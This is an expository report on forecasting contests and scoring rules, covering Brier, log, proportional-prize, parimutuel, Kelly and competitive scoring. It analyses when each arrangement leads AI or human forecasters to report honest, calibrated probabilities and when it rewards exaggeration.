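# Contests between AI forecasters as a way to get honest, calibrated probabilities

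## How forecasts are scored, and what a contest changes

In a forecasting contest, several forecasters give probabilities for the same event and divide a reward according to how their forecasts compare. Racecourse betting pools are an old example, and forecasting tournaments and Kaggle's machine-learning competitions are newer ones. The alternative is to reward each forecaster for its own accuracy, regardless of how the others do. The theory of separate rewards is simpler, but as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) observe in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, they are rare outside experimental laboratories, and most real forecasting settings are competitions.

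Large language models, which are programs trained on a lot of text, now make probability forecasts too, and whoever trains or uses them has to decide what to reward. Competition might lead them to give more honest and better calibrated probabilities than rewarding each one separately would, but it might also teach them to exaggerate or collude. The result depends largely on the reward formula and on what counts as a reward for a program that has no use for money.

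### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability should happen. The standard measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), and a lower ECE is better. To compute it, one groups the forecasts by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between that probability and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of forecasts.

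A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 0.3 chance of rain every day of the year. If it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy. Similarly, suppose half the questions in a set are about events with a 0.9 chance of happening and the other half are about events with a 0.1 chance. A forecaster who can tell them apart and answers 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who can't and answers 0.5 every time.

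Rewarding a low calibration error directly can reward a forecaster for hiding what it knows. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider events whose chances lie between one third and two thirds, and a forecaster who knows each chance exactly. Its honest forecasts are almost surely all different, so each group of identical forecasts contains only one event. The observed frequency in each group is therefore 0 or 1, and the measured error is at least one third. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets an error that shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows. Sorting the forecasts into wider bins does not fix this problem. Hartline and colleagues construct a measure that honest forecasts do minimise in expectation. But any satisfactory measure of calibration must approach zero for every calibrated forecaster as the sample grows, including one who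 knows only the base rate, so knowledge has to be rewarded in some other way.

### Proper scoring rules

It comes from proper scoring rules. A proper scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecast against the outcome so that stating one's true belief gives the highest expected score; it is strictly proper if every other statement gives a lower one. Glenn Brier devised the first in 1950, looking for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The Brier score is the squared error of the probability. Some authors treat it as a penalty and others turn it into a reward. In the reward form, a forecaster who states the probability *y* receives

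1 − (*y* − *x*)²,

where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecaster believes the probability is *p*, its expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *y*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *y*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*y* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on what the forecaster reports, and it is zero when *y* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 scores 0.91 on average by reporting 0.9, 0.90 by reporting 1, and 0.75 by reporting 0.5. Rounding 0.9 up to 1 therefore lowers the expected score by only 0.01, and a modest benefit from beating a rival could easily outweigh that loss.

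The log score is harsher. It is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecaster who gave the actual outcome 0% scores minus infinity, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains. Metaculus, a public forecasting website that uses this score, accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. A forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely expects a log score of about −0.33 for saying 90% and −0.47 for saying 99%.

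A calibration error measures only calibration, while a proper score also measures how informative the forecasts are. Waghmare and Ziegel set out a decomposition, used by meteorologists, in which the expected penalty equals miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones), plus the uncertainty in the events themselves. In the set of questions with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.25 in Brier terms. The forecaster that always gives 0.5 has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so its average penalty is 0.25. The informed forecaster has a discrimination of 0.16 and a penalty of 0.09. A third forecaster separates the events equally well but gives 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, and its penalty is 0.10. It is the only miscalibrated forecaster of the three, but it is far more useful than the one that always gives 0.5.

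Under any strictly proper rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but two such rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasts differently. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which the true probability is 0.7 and two forecasters report 0.9 and 0.51. The forecast of 0.51 has the better expected Brier score, while 0.9 has the better expected spherical score, which is also strictly proper. So the choice of rule can determine who wins the money in a contest.

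### One event, two models, five ways to pay

Suppose two models forecast the same yes-or-no event. Model A's own estimate of the probability is 0.9, and Model B's is 0.5. Both could be calibrated over many questions, since B may have less information. The table shows what each receives if both report their estimates honestly.

| Arrangement | Payment to each model | If the event happens | If it does not |
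|---|---|---|---|
| Solo scoring | Its own Brier reward | A 0.99, B 0.75 | A 0.19, B 0.75 |
| Competitive scoring rule | Its own Brier reward minus the average of its rivals' | A +0.24, B −0.24 | A −0.56, B +0.56 |
| Proportional-prize contest | A share of a prize of 1, in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual outcome | A 0.64, B 0.36 | A 0.17, B 0.83 |
| Parimutuel pool | A share of the pool of stakes, in proportion to its bet on the actual outcome; figures are net of a stake of 1 | A +0.29, B −0.29 | A −0.67, B +0.67 |
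| Winner-take-all contest | A prize of 1 for the best Brier reward | A 1, B 0 | A 0, B 1 |

Kilgour and Gerchak proposed the competitive rule in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). The parimutuel figures assume that each model divides its stake between "yes" and "no" in line with its forecast, which makes the pool a proportional-prize contest in which the contestants put up the prize. Real bettors, however, choose how much to bet, can put it all on one side, and never state a probability. A wagering mechanism combines competitive scoring with betting. Each contestant submits a forecast and a stake, and earns money according to its score relative to the others.

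### Two meanings of "honesty is the best policy"

Under solo scoring, A does best by saying 0.9, regardless of what B does. The same holds under the competitive rule. That rule subtracts B's score when calculating A's payment, but A's report cannot change B's score, so A's best report is still 0.9. This is called dominant-strategy honesty, meaning that an honest report is best whatever the other contestants do. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) use this argument in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* to prove dominant-strategy honesty for a family of contests in which each model also chooses a stake. Each model's forecast competes against a baseline that depends only on the other models' forecasts and stakes.

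Some other proofs of this kind require immutable beliefs, meaning that a contestant would not change its mind after seeing the others' forecasts. This is a strong assumption, because if B learned that a well-informed rival had said 0.9, B would have good reason to revise its own probability.

The proportional prize offers a weaker guarantee called equilibrium honesty, which means that honesty is a model's best report provided the others also play their equilibrium strategies. If both models believe 0.9 and both say so, neither can gain by saying anything else. But if A believes 0.9 and B says 0.5, A expects 0.595 of the prize by saying 0.9 and 0.600 by saying 1, so honesty is not A's best report. Peeters and Wolk (2019) prove in *Elicitation of expectations using Colonel Blotto* that honest reporting is the only equilibrium of a two-player contest of this type when both players know the true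 probabilities, a condition A and B do not meet because they disagree.

A winner-take-all contest can give a forecaster a strong incentive to misreport its belief. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks is 20% likely. If it instead reports more than 0.9, it wins whenever the event happens, which it thinks is 80% likely.

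### Reasons for holding a contest

Solo scoring already makes honesty the best policy, so the usual justification for a contest is the budget. In the table, solo scoring costs the organiser 1.74 if the event happens and 0.94 if it does not. The cost grows with every forecaster who joins, even those who know nothing, since anyone can earn B's 0.75 by saying 0.5. The proportional prize costs 1 in either case. The competitive rule costs the organiser nothing, because the forecaster with the worse score pays the one with the better score. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) notes that a proper score for one individual requires an outside subsidy, while a group can finance itself. A single large prize is also good publicity. Netflix offered $1,000,000 for the algorithm that best predicted its users' film ratings, and Witkowski and colleagues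 doubt that the company would have attracted the same attention without the prize.

Another reason to score forecasters against each other is that questions differ in difficulty. The best possible expected Brier reward is 0.75 on a fair coin toss and about 0.99 on an event with a 0.99 chance, so a model that answers mostly easy questions will look skilled. The Peer score on Metaculus compares each prediction with all the others on the same question, which Metaculus presents as a way to compensate for the question's difficulty. This is a good argument for comparing forecasters on the same questions, but a weaker one for rewarding them based on the comparison, since an organiser can give every model the same questions and still reward each separately.

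The remaining reason is effort. Peeters and Wolk suggest that the joy of winning may lead people to think harder than an individual payment would, and that a simple game is easier to explain. In *Eliciting Performance*, Dubey and Sahi (2014) find that prizes in proportion to output draw more output on average than one prize for the highest, if the contestants' skills differ enough and chance doesn't matter too much. But their contestants only decide how much to produce, while forecasters also decide what to say, and Witkowski and colleagues warn against treating the two kinds of contest alike.

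### Honest reports and accurate beliefs

The effort argument is about how accurate a model's belief is, which the honesty theorems don't address. Suppose the true chance of the event is 0.9 and model B honestly reports 0.5. An incentive to report its belief faithfully won't improve that forecast; B has to search for evidence or reason for longer. Proper scores do reward the improvement. Learning the true chance would raise B's expected Brier reward from 0.75 to 0.91. The gain is the same 0.16 under the competitive rule, because what B learns doesn't change A's score. So for a contestant that aims only to maximize its expected reward, the competitive rule adds no incentive to learn beyond what solo scoring gives at the same scale. Any extra effort would have to come from rivalry itself or from a different formula.

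A model can also err in the opposite direction, reporting 0.99 when its information supports 0.9. Its forecasts look the same as those of a model that honestly reports overconfident beliefs, because both are miscalibrated. So when measured calibration improves, we can't tell from that alone whether the reports or the beliefs improved. Experimenters can separate the two if they control what the forecasters know. Peeters and Wolk told some participants the true probabilities, so that only their reports could be wrong, and had others learn the probabilities from observation.

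### How a payment reaches a model

The theorems assume an agent that maximises its expected payoff. For people, the payoff is usually money. For an AI system, the same formula can be stated in a prompt, used as a reward in training, or used to select among models, and the theorems apply differently in each case.

A developer can describe the payment in the prompt, the text to which the model responds. Nobody pays anything, and the model's parameters don't change. The theorems guarantee nothing here, because describing a payoff to a model does not make the model maximise it. Only experiments can show whether the model will work out the best report, imitate the way people talk in contests, or disregard the scheme. Two formulas with the same best report could even produce different forecasts because one description mentions opponents.

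In training, software scores the model's forecasts and adjusts its parameters so that forecasts with higher scores become more likely. This pushes the model towards the forecasts the theorem describes, even if the model doesn't understand or want the reward. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that the expected value of a strictly proper score is best exactly when the stated probabilities equal the true probabilities given the inputs. This result concerns true probabilities rather than the model's beliefs, and the score penalises an honest mistake and a misreport alike. With limited data or an imperfect search, training may stop short of that optimum.

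Dominant-strategy results carry over to training fairly well, because the best forecast does not depend on what the rivals have learned so far. An equilibrium result depends on the rivals also having arrived at their equilibrium reports, and models that train against one another keep changing. Training can also target something other than the forecast, as when Luo and colleagues use the payouts to teach each model how much to stake.

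In selection, an organiser runs several models, compares their scores and keeps the best, as in the Netflix competition. Each model forecasts just as it would have done without a contest, so selection works if the comparison picks out the accurate ones. Suppose the true probability in the running example is 0.6. B's forecast of 0.5 is much closer than A's 0.9, and B's expected Brier reward is higher, at 0.75 against 0.67. Yet an organiser who keeps whichever model scores better on this single event will keep A six times in ten. Over many independent events of the same sort, the average scores settle near their expected values, and B wins. If the developers who enter the models know the rule beforehand, however, they are payoff-maximising agents of the sort the theorems describe, and they may build a model that exaggerates in order to win.

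## Proportional-prize and parimutuel contests in theory

Peeters and Wolk adapted their contest from the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel described in 1921. In Borel's game, two players each divide a fixed army among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. In the forecasting version, the battlefields are the possible outcomes of an event, and each player divides one unit of resources among them. The two players then split a fixed prize in proportion to the amounts they put on the outcome that occurred. Unspent resources are worth nothing, so each player spends the whole unit, and the amounts sum to one, like the probabilities in a forecast.

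### The equilibrium

Suppose both players know the probability *p*ⱼ of each outcome *j*. If a player puts *x*ⱼ on outcome *j* and its rival puts *y*ⱼ there, the player expects a share of the prize equal to

Σⱼ *p*ⱼ · *x*ⱼ / (*x*ⱼ + *y*ⱼ).

In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own allocation, so both put something on every outcome. If both left an outcome empty, either could gain by moving a small amount there, which would win the whole prize if that outcome occurred. If only one player backed an outcome, that player could gain by moving most of its stake to an outcome where it faces competition, because any positive amount left behind would still win the whole prize if the first outcome occurred.

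Each player must also get the same return from its last bit of resources on every outcome, or it would shift resources from one outcome to another. Adding a little to *x*ⱼ raises a player's expected share at the rate *p*ⱼ*y*ⱼ/(*x*ⱼ + *y*ⱼ)². For the rival, the rate is *p*ⱼ*x*ⱼ/(*x*ⱼ + *y*ⱼ)². Each rate is constant across outcomes, so their ratio, *y*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ, is constant too. Since both allocations add up to one, the ratio must be one, and the allocations are identical. The rate then simplifies to *p*ⱼ/(4*x*ⱼ), which is the same for every outcome only if *x*ⱼ is proportional to *p*ⱼ. Both sum to one, so *x*ⱼ equals *p*ⱼ. The only equilibrium is for both players to report the true probabilities.

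Peeters and Wolk state this theorem for three or more outcomes, each with a probability below one half, but the argument uses neither restriction, so it also holds for a yes-or-no event. They need the restrictions for a second version of the game, in which the whole prize goes to whoever put more on the outcome that occurred. That version has no equilibrium with fixed allocations, so players randomise, and the amount each puts on an outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and twice its probability. An outcome with a probability of 0.3 might get 0.05 or 0.55. The average amount equals the probability, but the organiser learns little from a single forecast.

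With a proportional prize, honesty is also an equilibrium for larger groups. Suppose all of a player's *n* − 1 rivals report the true probabilities, so that together they put (*n* − 1)*p*ⱼ on outcome *j*. If the player does the same, its return from a little more on outcome *j* is

*p*ⱼ · (*n* − 1)*p*ⱼ / (*n* *p*ⱼ)² = (*n* − 1)/*n*².

The probability cancels out, so the return is the same everywhere and the player has no reason to change its allocation. Duffy and Matros prove in *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games* (2015) that this equilibrium is unique for any number of players, even if some have more resources than others. Each player then expects a share of the prize equal to its share of the total resources. They credit the two-player case to a 1958 paper by Friedman on allocating advertising budgets.

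If both players know that an event has probability *p* and one departs from the equilibrium by reporting *p* + *d*, its expected share of the prize falls by about *d*²/(8*p*(1 − *p*)). Under the log score, the same error lowers the expected score by about *d*²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)), four times as much. So near the equilibrium, the proportional prize acts like a scaled-down log score. It penalises a given error more heavily when the event is very likely or very unlikely, whereas the Brier penalty is always *d*².

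The proof requires the probabilities to be common knowledge among the contestants, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. Only the organiser doesn't know them. Colleagues who have all studied the same sales figures might come close to this. In equilibrium, the players report their shared beliefs even if those beliefs are wrong. If both believe an event has a 0.7 chance when its real chance is 0.4, and each knows what the other believes, they will both report 0.7. In Peeters and Wolk's laboratory test, the contest did better than solo Brier scoring when players knew the probabilities, but not when they had to learn them.

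### When the contestants disagree

In the running example, model A believes 0.9 and model B believes 0.5, so the theorem does not apply. Peeters and Wolk don't work out this case, but the same reasoning about returns gives the best report. The formula and figures below are original calculations. Suppose a player believes the probabilities are *p*ⱼ and expects its rival to report *q*ⱼ. Its return on outcome *j* is *p*ⱼ*q*ⱼ/(*x*ⱼ + *q*ⱼ)², and this is equal across outcomes when *x*ⱼ + *q*ⱼ is proportional to the square root of *p*ⱼ*q*ⱼ. The two allocations together sum to 2, so

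*x*ⱼ = 2√(*p*ⱼ*q*ⱼ) / Σₖ √(*p*ₖ*q*ₖ) − *q*ⱼ.

If B reports honestly, the square roots for A are 0.671 for "yes" and 0.224 for "no". Rescaled to sum to 2, they become 1.5 and 0.5. Subtracting B's 0.5 from each leaves 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A's best report is therefore 100% "yes", although A's own probability of "no" is 10%.

Milder disagreement leads to much less exaggeration. Against a rival at 0.5, a player that believes 0.6 should report about 0.601, one that believes 0.8 should report 0.83, and one that believes 0.9 should report 1.00. Against such a rival, the exaggeration grows roughly with the cube of the disagreement.

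For beliefs above 0.9, the formula gives a negative amount for "no", which the rules don't allow, so the best report stays at 1. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version of the formula, due to Kovenock and Arjona, that covers such cases. The paper compares the calculation to pouring water. The player spends first on the outcome with the highest return, until that return falls to match the next outcome's. Against B, A's first bit of resources returns 1.8 per unit on "yes" and 0.2 on "no", and the return on "yes" drops to 0.2 only when A has spent everything.

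A gains only about 0.005 of the prize by reporting 1 instead of 0.9, and a player that believes 0.8 gains only about 0.0005 by reporting 0.83. People might well ignore such small gains, but an optimiser with enough data would not.

B should misreport too. If B believes 0.5 but expects A to report 0.9, its best report is 0.60. A puts only 0.1 on "no", so B can win most of the prize if the outcome is "no" with a modest stake, and can put more on "yes". Disagreement therefore moves both reports in the same direction, away from 0.5.

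If each model knows the other's belief, doesn't change its own, and expects the other to report strategically too, then in equilibrium A reports about 0.95 and B about 0.675. Honest reports would have odds of 9 to 1 for A and 1 to 1 for B. The equilibrium odds are about 18.7 to 1 and 2.1 to 1, so both have roughly doubled and A's are still nine times B's. An organiser who averages the reports gets 0.81, while the average belief is 0.70. By their own beliefs, each model would expect 0.595 of the prize if both were honest, but in equilibrium B expects 0.64 and A expects 0.54.

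In principle, the organiser could undo the distortion. In this equilibrium, A's belief in each outcome is proportional to the square of the total that both models put on it, divided by what B put on it. For the reports of 0.95 and 0.675, this recovers A's belief of 0.9, and the corresponding calculation recovers B's belief of 0.5. But this works only if the organiser is sure that each model knew the other's belief and played the equilibrium exactly. If A had believed 0.95 and reported it honestly, its report would have been the same.

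### More rivals, more exaggeration

Adding contestants makes the problem worse if they disagree. The table gives a player's best report when all its rivals report 0.5. These are also original calculations, using the same formula with the rivals' allocations added together.

| Own belief | One rival | Two rivals | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
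| 0.8 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a two-player contest, a player that moves resources to "yes" sharply lowers its own return there, because it supplies much of the total on that side. In a crowd, its allocation hardly changes the total, so the return barely falls and the player keeps moving resources to the same side. With ten rivals at 0.5, a player that believes 0.59 or more should claim to be certain. A player that believes 0.9 raises its expected share by about 8%, from 0.139 to 0.150, if it exaggerates to 1, compared with less than 1% against a single rival.

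Joseph Oller, a Spanish entrepreneur, invented parimutuel betting in 1867, and it still handles billions of dollars a year. A racecourse bettor who wants to maximise expected winnings and is too small to move the odds will put everything on the horse that offers the best value. The bet shows that the bettor thinks the horse's chances are better than the odds imply, but not how much better.

### The parimutuel consensus mechanism

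One way around this is to let people state probabilities and have software place their bets. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale described the equilibrium of such a system in 1959, and *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* (Freeman and Pennock, 2018) studies it as a contest. Each contestant submits a probability and a stake. A proxy then bets the stake and keeps moving the money to whichever outcome offers the highest expected profit, until no proxy can increase its expected profit by switching.

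For a yes-or-no event, the organiser can compute the result directly by finding the price at which the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts are equal. At a price of π, a "yes" contract costs π and pays 1 if the event happens, while a "no" contract costs 1 − π and pays 1 if it doesn't. Proxies for contestants who reported more than π spend their whole stake on "yes", and proxies for those who reported less spend it on "no". A contestant who reported exactly π expects to break even on either contract, so its proxy buys just enough to make the numbers equal. Each pair of "yes" and "no" contracts costs 1 and pays 1, so the organiser breaks even. Eisenberg and Gale proved that exactly one such price exists.

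Freeman and Pennock give an example with four contestants, who report 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and stake 1, 1, 3 and 6. A "yes" contract costs 0.6 and a "no" contract costs 0.4. The fourth contestant's stake buys ten "yes" contracts, and the first two contestants' stakes buy two and a half "no" contracts each. That leaves the "no" side five contracts short. The third contestant, who reported exactly 0.6, buys those five with 2 of the 3 units staked and gets the other unit back.

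When A and B each stake 1 and report honestly, the price is 0.5. A buys two "yes" contracts and expects a profit of 0.8. B, which believes 0.5, buys two "no" contracts and expects to break even. The price would be the same if A believed 0.6 or 0.99. Eisenberg and Gale already considered it a flaw that some bettors' beliefs can have no effect on the odds. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, derive the general formula for equal stakes. With two contestants, the price is the median of their two beliefs and 0.5. With *n* contestants, it is the median of all their beliefs and the fractions 1/*n*, 2/*n*, …, (*n* − 1)/*n*.

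#### Why small groups can manipulate it

B can do much better than break even by pretending to agree with A, which lets it bet against A at excellent odds. Suppose B knows that A will report 0.9, so it reports 0.89. The median of 0.9, 0.89 and 0.5 is 0.89, so that becomes the price. A's stake now buys only 1.12 "yes" contracts. Because B reported exactly the price, its proxy supplies the matching 1.12 "no" contracts at 0.11 each, for a total of about 0.12. B thinks each "no" contract is worth 0.5, so it expects a profit of 0.44.

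The trick works only if B knows A's report precisely. If B overshoots and reports 0.95, the price is 0.9, and B's proxy spends its whole stake on "yes" contracts that B thinks are worth only 0.5 each. Its expected loss is also about 0.44. These figures are original to this report, but they agree with a theorem by Freeman and Pennock. Under the theorem, a profitable misreport must equal the price it produces, and the price under honest reporting must either lie between the misreport and the contestant's true belief or equal that belief, as it does for B. In Freeman and Pennock's example, three contestants with equal stakes believe the probability is 0.4, 0.67 and 0.8 respectively. The middle one expects to break even if it reports honestly and to gain 0.056 if it reports 0.6.

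Any design that fixed the problem would have to give up something else. Freeman and Pennock cite a 2017 theorem that no wagering mechanism can have all four of these properties: honesty is always a contestant's best policy, honest contestants never expect to lose money, the organiser never pays a subsidy, and no two contestants are left wanting to make a further bet with each other. The parimutuel consensus mechanism gives up the first. Theorists have usually preferred to give up the last, but Freeman and Pennock point out that nearly all real betting systems keep it, because the chance to trade is what attracts people.

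#### Why large groups cannot

A contestant can profit from misreporting only by shifting the price, and one contestant among thousands can hardly shift it. If the price doesn't move, a false report only makes the contestant's proxy place a bet that suits a belief the contestant doesn't hold. The mechanism is also envy-free, meaning that no contestant would prefer another's contracts to its own if it could afford them, so no contestant gains by posing as someone with a different belief.

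Freeman and Pennock prove that the mechanism is "incentive compatible in the large". They explain in their shorter paper that this guarantee is weaker than dominant-strategy honesty, because honesty is best only as the number of contestants grows large, and only on average over what the others might report. A contestant who knew every other report might still gain by lying.

Freeman and Pennock tested how large a contest must be to discourage misreporting, using forecasts of 1,643 American football games from an online contest called ProbabilitySports. Each game had between 64 and 1,574 forecasters. The contest had no stakes, so they generated stakes at random. They then picked 50 contestants per game, assumed that each had reported their true belief and knew everyone else's report, and searched for a different report that would earn that contestant more. When a few contestants held most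 of the money, 55 of the 82,150 contestants could gain by misreporting. Those 55 had stakes averaging 119 times the mean, and the best misreport earned them an extra 1 to 2% of their stake. When all stakes were equal, nobody could gain. Profitable misreports were more common in smaller groups, available to about 10% of contestants in random groups of ten and under 2% in groups of fifty.

These figures overstate the danger for any given group size because real contestants don't know all the other reports. But even the smallest groups had ten members, and the danger would be far greater in a contest between two or three AI models.

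The price can be a poor forecast even if everyone is honest. If a very large crowd has equal stakes and beliefs spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the average belief is 0.9, but the price settles at 0.83, where the fraction of people who believe in a higher probability equals the price. Brown and Lin (2003), in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, find the same tendency in several plausible cases. In equilibrium, people bet too little on favourites and too much on longshots, much as they do at real racetracks. An organiser who uses this mechanism should therefore keep the individual reports and combine them some other way.

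### Bettors who maximise the logarithm of their wealth

The contestants discussed so far all maximize their expected payout. A Kelly bettor instead maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth, which also makes its wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. It never risks everything on an outcome that might not occur, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

This change can make bets honest. Suppose a bettor divides its wealth among all the outcomes, putting a fraction *x*ⱼ on outcome *j*, whose price is πⱼ. If *j* occurs, its wealth is multiplied by *x*ⱼ/πⱼ. The expected logarithm of that multiple is

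Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ln *x*ⱼ − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ln πⱼ.

The first term is the expected log score of the forecast *x*. A bettor too small to affect the prices can't change the second term, so its best policy is to bet on each outcome in proportion to its probability, whatever the odds.

The resulting prices are also more sensible. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock prove in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) that the market price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If A and B are equally rich and treat the price as given, the price is 0.7. A then bets two thirds of its wealth on "yes", and B bets two sevenths of its wealth on "no". Unlike in the consensus mechanism, the price depends on how confident A is.

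In a contest between two models, each model's report affects the prices. Suppose A believes the event has a probability of 0.9 and B reports 0.5. If A maximises its expected share of the prize, its best report is 1. If it maximises the expected logarithm of its share, its best report is 0.82, which is below its belief because the logarithm heavily penalises receiving a very small share if the event doesn't happen. With ten rivals at 0.5, the best report for the logarithmic contestant rises to 0.89, and with a hundred it is 0.90. These figures are also original calculations. A larger group therefore brings a logarithmic contestant's report closer to its belief, but pushes a contestant that maximises its expected prize towards extreme reports.

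*The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* (Johnstone, 2007) builds a scoring rule on the same idea. Johnstone shows that Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive rule can be read as the result of Kelly bets at fixed outside odds. He then modifies it so that the forecasters bet against one another in a closed tournament, each trying to accumulate as much wealth as possible in the long run and ruin the rest. The modified rule is no longer proper, but Johnstone finds that near-honesty is an equilibrium under realistic conditions. The figures above suggest that how close forecasters come to honesty depends a good deal on how many of them there are.

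With human forecasters, logarithmic utility is an assumption about their attitude to risk, and many won't fit it. An organiser who trains a model on its payouts can use the logarithm of the payout as the reward.

### Two models with different data

The proportional prize has its cleanest guarantee of honesty when the probabilities are common knowledge among the forecasters, but that condition is hard to meet for two models with different data. They would first have to exchange their evidence or forecasts and arrive at a common probability, with each informed that the other had done so. The prize would then reward honest reports of that probability, but by then the organiser could get the same number by scoring either model alone, so the contest would add little.

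The equilibrium at 0.95 and 0.675 depends on a different assumption, that each model knows the other's belief but does not update on it. Chambers and colleagues call such disagreement "stubborn" and think it is common in disputes over health and the environment, where people differ for reasons other than the information they have. The assumption is strange for models that disagree only because they have seen different data, since B should move towards 0.9 if it learns that A has good evidence for 0.9.

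A more natural assumption is that each model knows roughly how good the other's data are but not what they show. Suppose the event has a prior probability of 0.5, A has data that point to the correct outcome 90% of the time, and B has no data. B doesn't know which way A's data point, so it believes 0.5 and its best report is 0.5. A knows that B has no data, so it has no reason to revise its own belief. When A's data favour "yes", it believes 0.9 and, against a rival reporting 0.5, should report 1. When they favour "no", it should report 0. These reports form an equilibrium in which A always claims certainty but is wrong 10% of the time, even though neither model is mistaken about anything or unwilling to revise its beliefs.

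Better-matched rivals also exaggerate. Suppose both models have data that are right 90% of the time, with independent errors. In one equilibrium, each reports 0.98 when its data favour "yes" and 0.02 when they favour "no", although its belief is 0.9 or 0.1. When one model's data favour "yes", its rival's data may still favour "no", so the rival will on average put less on "yes" than the model does. The model therefore gains by staking more on "yes" than its belief of 0.9. Over many such questions, each model would have an expected calibration error of about 0.08, even though its beliefs are perfectly calibrated. The distortion is smaller when the data are weaker. Models whose data are right 80% of the time report 0.86, and those whose data are right 70% of the time report 0.72.

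(The figures in the last two paragraphs are original calculations as well, and they assume that each model maximises its expected share of the prize.)

The consensus mechanism's guarantee applies to large groups in which no single stake matters much, so it doesn't cover two models. Kelly-style rewards might help, but they also need a group of some size before reports come close to beliefs. With two models, then, the proportional prize elicits nearly honest forecasts mainly when the models have weak evidence or already agree closely. When one model knows much more than the other, the contest most distorts the better-informed forecast, which the organiser most needs.

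## Payment by score relative to rivals

A proportional prize distorts forecasts because it divides a contestant's result by the group's total, which includes the contestant's own report. Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive scoring rule subtracts instead. In a contest with *n* forecasters, forecaster *i* receives

*s*ᵢ − (sum of the rivals' scores)/(*n* − 1),

where *s*ᵢ is its own proper score. The forecaster can't change the second term, so honesty remains its best report, provided that it can't influence the event or make a deal with its rivals.

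Splitting a prize in proportion to scores gives forecasters a reason to misreport, even if the score is proper. Suppose an organiser divides a prize this way using Brier rewards, and model A believes the event has a 0.9 probability while model B believes 0.5. If both are honest, their rewards total 1.74 when the event happens and 0.94 when it doesn't, so a small increase in A's reward raises its share of the prize more when the event doesn't happen. A therefore does better by hedging towards that outcome, and if B reports 0.5, A's best report is about 0.79. (This is an original calculation, as are the other worked figures below that have no named source.) Witkowski and colleagues explain that the divisor differs between outcomes, which biases forecasts towards the less likely one.

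### The same incentive as solo scoring

Under the competitive rule with the Brier score, A gains 0.24 if the event happens and loses 0.56 if it doesn't. By its own estimate, it expects 0.9 × 0.24 − 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.16. If it reported 1, it would gain 0.25 or lose 0.75, and would expect 0.15. Exaggerating therefore lowers A's expected payment by 0.01, the same as under solo scoring. In general, a report that differs from the forecaster's belief by *d* lowers the expected payment by *d*² under both schemes, so this kind of contest gives the same incentive for honesty as solo scoring. An organiser who wants a stronger incentive can multiply every solo score by ten, which requires no rivals.

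B also expects to gain 0.16. Each model's expected gain is the squared difference between its own belief and its rival's report, or the average of those squared differences if it has several rivals. Since the payments sum to zero, A and B can't both be right about their expected gains. If the true probability is 0.6, A loses an average of 0.08 per event and B gains it.

This mutual optimism gives people a reason to enter without a subsidy, but it disappears if they know who is better informed. In the earlier case where B has no data and A's data are right 90% of the time, B expects to lose 0.16 per question and would rather stay out. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* allows the organiser to pay each forecaster a subsidy set in advance, which can make entering worthwhile for B without affecting honesty. Participation is less of a problem with AI models, because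 a developer can enter them.

*Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) shows that competitive scoring rules of Kilgour and Gerchak's form are the only smooth payment formulas that meet four conditions. The formula must treat all forecasters alike, make honesty each forecaster's best strategy whatever the others report, and neither cost nor earn the organiser anything. In addition, a forecaster who raises its own expected payment by changing its report must never raise anyone else's.

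The proof shows that if a forecaster's best report never depends on its rivals' reports, and its rivals lose when it gains, then its payment must be a sum of separate terms, one for each forecaster's report. The term for its own report must be a proper score, and the term for each rival's report must be a proper score with a minus sign. Equal treatment requires the same score for everyone, and a balanced budget sets the weight on each rival's score at 1/(*n* − 1). Every contest in this class therefore pays each forecaster its own score minus the average of its rivals' scores.

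### Unequal stakes

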